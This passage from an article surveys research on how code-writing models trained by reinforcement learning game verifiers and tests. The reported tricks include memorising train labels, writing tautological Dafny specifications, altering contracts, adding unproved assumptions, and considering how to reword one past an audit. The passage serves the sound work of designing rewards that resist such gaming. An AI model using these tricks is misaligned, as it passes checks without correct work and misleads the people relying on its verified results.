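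This definition differs from the one used for properties in earlier sections. A contract that accepts a number's prime factors in any order is weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, although every output it allows is correct. A strong contract can also be wrong. The misread "second largest" condition in the previous section allows exactly one output for each list, but that output is wrong for [7, 7, 4].

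In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on existing contracts and took more care to prevent other kinds of cheating. The models wrote the code and the hints the verifier needs to complete a proof. A fully verified program scored between 2 and 3. A program that altered the contract scored no more than 0 even if it verified, and one that assumed what it was supposed to prove scored −2 or less. A partial proof that used neither trick scored between 0 and 1, depending on the share of required proof steps that succeeded. The researchers fixed the number of steps in advance so that a model couldn't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

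On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, the share of verified programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. An otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. These precautions keep the policy from weakening a contract, but they don't strengthen one that was already weak. If a DafnyBench contract can be satisfied by returning a constant, a program that does so counts towards the 93.5%.

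### Renaming the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task where models memorised the known cases. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels.

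A model can pass this check by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Some models made the list look like a rule. One wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1 or any of several other named cars, which together covered all the eastbound trains.

Helff and colleagues detected these lists with isomorphic perturbation testing. They renamed every train and car, kept colours and other attributes the same, and applied the model's rule again. The rule "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" still works after the change, but a list of old names matches nothing. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original trains and fails on the renamed ones. This is a metamorphic test in which the rule is the program, the original trains are the source input and the renamed trains are the follow-up input.

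On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano took the shortcut 368 times and the larger GPT-5 took it four times. GPT-5-mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting, but took it 32 times at the medium setting and more than 80 times at the highest. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder tasks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models that Helff and colleagues believed had not been through this kind of reinforcement learning took none. Two of the three Olmo models that had been through it also took none, so the training doesn't always produce shortcuts. All these models are now old, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

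The training experiment is better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. They rewarded one copy on the original trains and the other on the renamed trains, and tracked both scores for each copy.

For the copy trained on the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score on the original trains then kept rising while the score on the renamed trains levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is direct evidence that changing the check can remove the incentive to memorise, although it comes from one run of each kind with a small model.

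The task was also to write logic rules, not general programs. A rule that lists names is easy to recognise and fails after one renaming. Renaming would not expose a rule that lists a separate description of each known train's attributes, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car and two short cars, or a blue car with a flat roof". Only trains with new combinations of cars would show that such a rule doesn't generalise.

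### Programs that combine both tricks

The train task and Tan's contracts had opposite weaknesses. The train labels were strict enough to reject a rule that called every train eastbound, but they covered only the known trains. Dafny checked code against Tan's contracts in every case, but some of the contracts required almost nothing. Fresh inputs keep a model from passing by memorising answers, but the properties must also be strong to rule out trivial code.

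A training setup needs both protections at once, because a single program can combine the two tricks:

```python
def my_sort(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    return []
```

This function passes the example, and its output is in order for every list. Adding a known example to a weak property helps catch accidental faults, such as a function that always returns an empty list. But a policy that has access to the example, or is trained on it often enough, can write a function that returns the stored answer for that input and an empty list for everything else. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input would reject that function.

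Shortest paths have no such simple fix. Together, the five checks in the earlier table caught every faulty program, but one was an exact example, a chain with weights 2 and 3, whose answer a policy could store. Randomly generated chains would prevent this, and they are easy to check because the distance between two points on a chain is the sum of the weights between them.

Even so, a policy could write a program that adds up the weights when the network is a single chain and otherwise returns the smallest weight. On connected networks, this program passes all five checks, including the version with random chains, but most of its answers are wrong.

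The earlier relation about joining the two endpoints directly does catch it. Adding a link of weight 4 between the ends of the 2-and-3 chain should reduce the distance from 5 to 4, but the program returns 2. Mutants made by a single small change would be unlikely to resemble this program, so a high mutation score is weak evidence that the same properties would remain reliable as a training reward.

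## Training a model that writes its own properties

Suppose a policy writes both a program and its tests, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes them. The policy writes a sorting function that drops duplicates, so [3, 3, 1] becomes [1, 3]. It could earn the reward by correcting the function or by writing a test that expects [1, 3]. Training reinforces whichever happens more often among the samples that pass, so the policy may learn to write tests that accept its bugs instead of learning to fix them.

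*MONA* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Gemini model wrote tests for a task and then wrote the code. The main reward for the code was the fraction of those tests that it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the reward across the two steps. It did not do this under the paper's alternative method, in which the reward for the code does not influence the earlier test-writing step. Gemini models were already good at such tasks, so the researchers prompted the model to perform badly at first to leave room for improvement during training.

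That experiment had no version with properties. One can plausibly argue that properties would have been harder to shape than examples, but there is a serious objection to each premise of that argument.

### Are properties harder to shape?

In an example-based test, the policy picks the input, so it can pick one that misses a bug. For example, a test that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] is correct, but a sorting function that drops duplicates still passes it. A property is tested on inputs from a generator, and a generator that produces lists of small numbers will soon produce one with a duplicate, which can expose the bug.

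Even a complete property can miss a fault if the policy also writes the generator. In Hypothesis, `st.lists(number, unique=True)` generates only lists without duplicates, and the faulty function passes the property on those lists. The training software can supply the generator instead, at least when the task makes clear which inputs are valid. But the policy could still exclude lists with duplicates by adding a precondition.

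Reviewers can miss a bad property even though properties are short. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they read, and a training run produces far more tests than people could read. A weak property is even harder to catch than an incorrect one because it contains no false statement, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

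The last premise concerns copying. A policy that writes examples can run its faulty program, or work out what it returns, and use that as the expected output. A property has no expected output to fill in. However, it can restate the program's logic:

```python
assert ys == sorted(set(xs))
```

Converting the list to a set removes its duplicates, so this assertion holds for the faulty function on every list. It is also more harmful than a copied output, because the example that expects [1, 3] rejects correct programs on only one list, while this assertion rejects them on every list with a duplicate.

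A vacuous property is even easier to write than a copied output, because the policy can reuse a tautology such as `len(ys) >= 0` across tasks without predicting what its program returns for a particular input. If such checks appear among the early samples, training could reinforce them quickly.

### What a reference solution can filter out

Training tasks often come with a reference solution. The training software can run every test on that solution and give no reward for any test that the solution fails. This removes the test with the copied output and the test with the restated logic, because a correct sort fails both.

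This filter also guarantees that every surviving example-based test rejects some programs. If the reference solution returns *y* for the input *x*, a test with that input survives only if it expects *y*, so it rejects any program that returns something else for *x*. This is true of even a very easy test, such as sorting an empty list.

A strong, true property and a vacuous one both pass on every correct program, so telling them apart requires running them on a program known to be wrong.

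The table shows the reward for three properties of a sorting function under different filters. The policy's own code drops duplicates, and the program known to be faulty returns its input unchanged.

| Property | Own code passes | Reference solution passes | Faulty program fails | Reference passes and faulty program fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the output is an ordered rearrangement of the input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
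| Wrong: each number in the output is larger than the one before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacuous: the output's length is at least 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the policy's own code, the honest property is the only one that earns nothing. A filter that uses only faulty programs would give the full reward to `assert False`, because it fails on every program. The two filters single out the honest property only when used together.

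A weak property can still be rewarded. "The output is in order" holds for the reference solution and fails for the program that returns its input, so it earns 1 in the last column, but it also passes on the policy's own faulty code. Adding a second faulty program that drops duplicates would expose the weakness. The known faults therefore need to resemble the policy's own mistakes, which change during training.

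### Rewards that use faulty programs

One source of faulty programs is mutation. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, trained models to write unit tests with the reward

0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference solution) + 0.8 × (share of mutants caught)

A set of vacuous tests scores 0.2, while a set that passes on the reference solution and catches half the mutants scores 0.6. Each test also gets separate credit for the mutants it is the first to catch, so a vacuous test gains little from being grouped with good ones. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, does not count toward the reward. The researchers point out that a check such as `f(x) is not None` can run much of a function but barely distinguish correct from faulty behaviour.

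On one benchmark, the study's 4-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. The strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method caught 31.3% with 4.7 tests. The study covers ordinary unit tests and doesn't compare properties with examples.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *HarnessLLM*. They gave two copies of a model the description of a programming problem and a faulty program that another model had written to solve it. One copy wrote example-based tests, and the other wrote test harnesses, each with its own generators and a function to check the outputs. That function could check properties, compare the output with that of a slow but simple solution, or use fixed expected outputs, so a harness isn't always a property-based test.

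Both copies had the same reward. A test received 1 if the reference solution passed it and the faulty program failed it. It received 0.1 if its check was wrong or too weak to reveal the fault, but its inputs were valid and at least one made the two programs give different outputs. Otherwise it received nothing. A vacuous check with a good generator could therefore receive 0.1, which Liu and colleagues accepted to encourage useful inputs.

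The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from examples of successful tests written by a larger model. A test is invalid if the reference solution fails it.

| Benchmark and measure | Examples, before | Harnesses, before | Examples, after | Harnesses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+Fix, invalid | 11.3% | 17.7% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
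| LiveCodeBench, invalid | 8.2% | 23.7% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Codeforces, invalid | 23.6% | 46.9% | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| MBPP+Fix, fault exposed | 44.6% | 62.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, fault exposed | 42.9% | 42.1% | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces, fault exposed | 59.5% | 46.0% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

Before training, harnesses were invalid much more often than examples. This was partly because each harness answer contained five tests and each example answer only one, so a harness answer had more chances to be wrong. After training, the two were invalid about equally often, and harnesses exposed between 1.4 and 4.8 percentage points more of the faults.

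The model is trained so that it no longer needs a reference solution. When Liu and colleagues used its harnesses to choose among eight programs written by Qwen3-32B, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved rose from 63.5% to 69.5%.

The experiment leaves open whether a model would shape its tests to excuse mistakes in its own code, because that code played no part in the reward. It does show that a model can learn to write harnesses at least as well as it learns to write examples when the reward uses both a correct and a faulty program.

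A trained tester can also supply the reward for a different model. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the unit tests used to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The gains were comparable to those from training with ground-truth tests. The larger model couldn't shape the tests that determined its reward because it didn't write them.

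### Specifications that verify trivially

The clearest evidence about properties that models write themselves comes from formal specifications. The verifier covers every valid input, so the model can't pass by choosing a test generator that avoids the inputs where its code fails.

Yan, Che and colleagues (*Re:Form*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. Given the code, the models wrote preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants (conditions the proof needs that stay true on every pass through a loop). At first, the models earned reward when the result compiled and when Dafny verified it. This is like rewarding a property because the program passes it, even if the property requires very little.

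The policy learned to write trivial clauses instead of ones that were hard to prove. One postcondition was that −1.111 equals −1.111. Another was a condition on every item in a list, followed by "or true".

Some specifications looked more reasonable but allowed wrong programs. One program searches an *n* × *n* grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a "p" and guarantees that the returned position holds it. The policy's version guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than *n*, so a program that returns (−1, −1) for every grid satisfies it.

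Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward, which compares the policy's specification with the reference. It requires two implications:

pre<sub>ref</sub> ⇒ pre<sub>new</sub>

pre<sub>ref</sub> ⇒ (post<sub>new</sub> ⇒ post<sub>ref</sub>)

The first means the new specification must cover every input the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, any output the new postcondition accepts must also satisfy the reference postcondition. Dafny attempts to prove both.

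These checks block the obvious tricks. The precondition `false` makes any program verify, since it leaves no valid inputs, but it fails the first check whenever the reference allows any input. The postcondition `true` fails the second check unless the reference is equally trivial. The postcondition `false` passes the second check, because a false statement implies anything, so the verification reward is still needed to rule it out: no working program can satisfy it.

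The next table gives results for 512 programs held out of training. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference specification.

| Model size | Training | Verified | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 26.6% |
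| 3 billion | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the smallest model's verification rate nearly tripled, but its share of strong specifications rose by less than three points. Assuming every strong specification also verified, strong ones fell from 54% to 22% of the verified specifications. Adding the subset reward raised this proportion to 46%. The verification reward alone also lowered the proportion for larger models, but by less. For the largest model, it fell from 54% to 40%, then rose to 64% with the subset reward added.

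The subset reward can only be as strict as the reference specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and Dafny checked only that the code met them, so some could be weak too.

The princess program also shows how easily a reader can miss a gap in a specification. Yan and colleagues print a specification from the model trained with the subset reward and describe it as strictly stronger than the reference, because it also covers grids without a princess. It requires that if both coordinates are −1, the grid has no "p", and that if neither is −1, the grid has a "p" at that position. The printed version doesn't cover the case where exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that returns (−1, 0) for every grid satisfies it. The second implication should have ruled this specification out, so the printed version may be incomplete.

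### Scoring a specification with wrong outputs

The subset reward is all or nothing, so improving a specification that already beats a weak reference does not increase the reward. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many wrong outputs a specification rejects. To create these wrong outputs, it runs the program on inputs proposed by a language model, records the real outputs, and has the model replace each one with a plausible wrong value.

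One of their programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the correct output is 5, and the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth wrong output is 99 for the empty list. One specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be no smaller than any element, so it rejects only the 3. A better one covers every list and also requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of the list's elements. It rejects every wrong output except the 99.

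The reward is 0.05 if the software can extract a program from the answer, plus 0.15 if the program compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. The first specification earns 0.625 and the second 0.875.

Under these rules alone, the postcondition `true` would earn 0.5, while an informative specification that Dafny couldn't prove would earn 0.2. A policy that often failed at proofs would earn more by writing vacuous specifications. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to any answer with a vacuous annotation, such as the postcondition `true` or the precondition `false`. Answers that change the program or add unproved assumptions also earn zero.

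The rule helps only with the vacuous forms that the software recognises. "The result is at least −1" is true of the maximum program and rejects none of the four wrong outputs. If the software didn't flag this property as trivial, the property would still earn 0.5. Huang and colleagues did not train a model without the rule, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

They did remove two other parts of the reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tested on 232 programs from a benchmark not used in training, with eight attempts at each program.

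| Reward | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the wrong-output tests | below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the verification reward | below 1.7% | 29.4% |

Without the verification reward, the model rejected the most wrong outputs but wrote fewer provable specifications than before training. This result matches the sorting table, where a filter that uses only faulty programs rewards a wrong property. The verification rates are very low (4.4% is about 82 of 1,856 attempts), so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

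With a 7-billion-parameter model, SpecRL's full reward raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%, while a reward modelled on Re:Form's left it at 17.6%. One program, which searches a list for an item with a given name, may explain the difference. The reference specification required only that a reported match exist, and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward also required the program to report any match in the first position, and its specification rejected five. Because that specification was already stronger than the reference, it received the maximum score. The SpecRL model required the program to report a match exactly when one exists anywhere in the list, and its specification rejected all eight.

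SpecRL treats an output as wrong if the given program never returns it. That works when the program is trustworthy, but not when the policy wrote it. In the misread "second largest" task, the user wanted 4 for [7, 7, 4], but the code returns 7. The correct answer could then be treated as wrong, and a specification would earn reward for rejecting it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows how closely a specification describes the code and doesn't recover an intention that the code fails to express.

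### Auditing what the policy submits

Another approach is to keep the policy from writing the specification. In the study by Ma and colleagues described in the previous section, the policy writes code and proof steps for a fixed specification, and an audit can overrule the verifier.

The audit extracts the specification from each submission and compares its clauses with the original. It ignores changes in layout, the order of independent clauses and the names of local variables. It fails a submission that weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition or deletes a clause. It also searches for commands that make the verifier accept a step without proof, such as unchecked assumptions, lemmas with no proof, and instructions to skip part of the program. It allows such commands if the task's author included them.

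One task had a specification that no program could satisfy. The model worked this out and added an assumption, and the verifier then reported that every proof step had succeeded. The submission would have earned the full bonus without the audit, but it received the heaviest penalty. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

By the end of training, the largest model's submissions almost never failed the audit on DafnyBench, and 0.4% failed it on code generation for SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real software issues. These figures count only cheating that the audit can detect. Comparing specifications is reliable because the original is known, but the search for forbidden commands depends on having a complete list of them, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

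A model that writes its own properties has no original to compare them with. Even in this study, the model writes its own loop invariants, which can be vacuous. For tasks where only the proof is missing, Ma and colleagues take conditions from a reference proof, hide them from the model, and use the verifier to check whether the model's invariants are strong enough to prove those conditions.

The way the researchers insert a hidden condition greatly affects how often programs with vacuous invariants pass. If the condition is added to the loop as another invariant, it can help prove itself, because the verifier may assume that all the invariants hold at the start of a pass when it checks that they still hold at the end. Programs with deliberately vacuous invariants passed most of the checks this way. When the researchers inserted each condition as a separate assertion instead, the pass rate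 for those programs fell to about a third of its previous level. The researchers also had to discard roughly two thirds of the hidden conditions on DafnyBench because the verifier could prove them without any help from the model.

### Tautologies in synthetic data

Trivial conditions can also accumulate without reinforcement learning. If a team generates programs with a language model and keeps the ones that pass verification, this selection favours easy specifications, just as a reward would.

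In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in Dafny2Verus, a synthetic collection of programs translated from Dafny for the Rust verifier Verus, had preconditions and postconditions that were always true. This made the programs trivial to verify, which Yang and colleagues call a known problem in synthetic data for verification. They used the collection to test a proof-repair method, not to train a model, but a model trained on the same data could learn to write specifications that are always true.

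To clean the set of tasks, the researchers asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each program's specification made it trivial. They followed the majority verdict and kept 67 tasks. The paper doesn't report how often the model was right.

A tautology does no harm if the rest of the specification is strong. The introductory example in the same paper is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its precondition, that *n* is at least 0, is always true because *n* is a natural number, but its postcondition requires the exact sum, *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A filter that rejected every specification containing a tautology would discard this one.

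### From proved specifications to sampled properties

No published experiment seems to have compared two copies of a policy, one trained on properties it wrote for its own code and the other on examples it wrote. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers up to December 2025 and sorts rewards into five types: execution, coverage, similarity, retrieval and preference. Properties have no separate type, and a property-based test would count as execution.

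Re:Form's policy drifted towards vacuous specifications. That a policy rewarded for passing its own property-based tests would drift towards vacuous tests is only an inference from this result, and the two settings differ in ways that could make the drift weaker or stronger.

Requiring a proof discourages the policy from writing strong conditions, because it loses the reward if it includes a true clause that Dafny can't prove. A property-based test needs no proof. When the code is correct, a strong true property passes just as a vacuous one does, so the policy gains nothing by weakening it.

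When its code is wrong, a policy has an incentive to write a vacuous property, which any code would pass. Suppose a policy solves a task 90% of the time and writes a property that catches all its mistakes. Switching to a vacuous property raises its chance of reward from 90% to 100%. On a task it solves only 10% of the time, the same switch raises the chance from 10% to 100%. The incentive is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where a reliable check would be most useful.

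When a property is checked on sampled inputs, the policy can also keep the property strong but narrow the range of inputs the generator produces. A program known to be faulty can expose this too, but only if all the inputs that trigger its fault are ones the policy left out.
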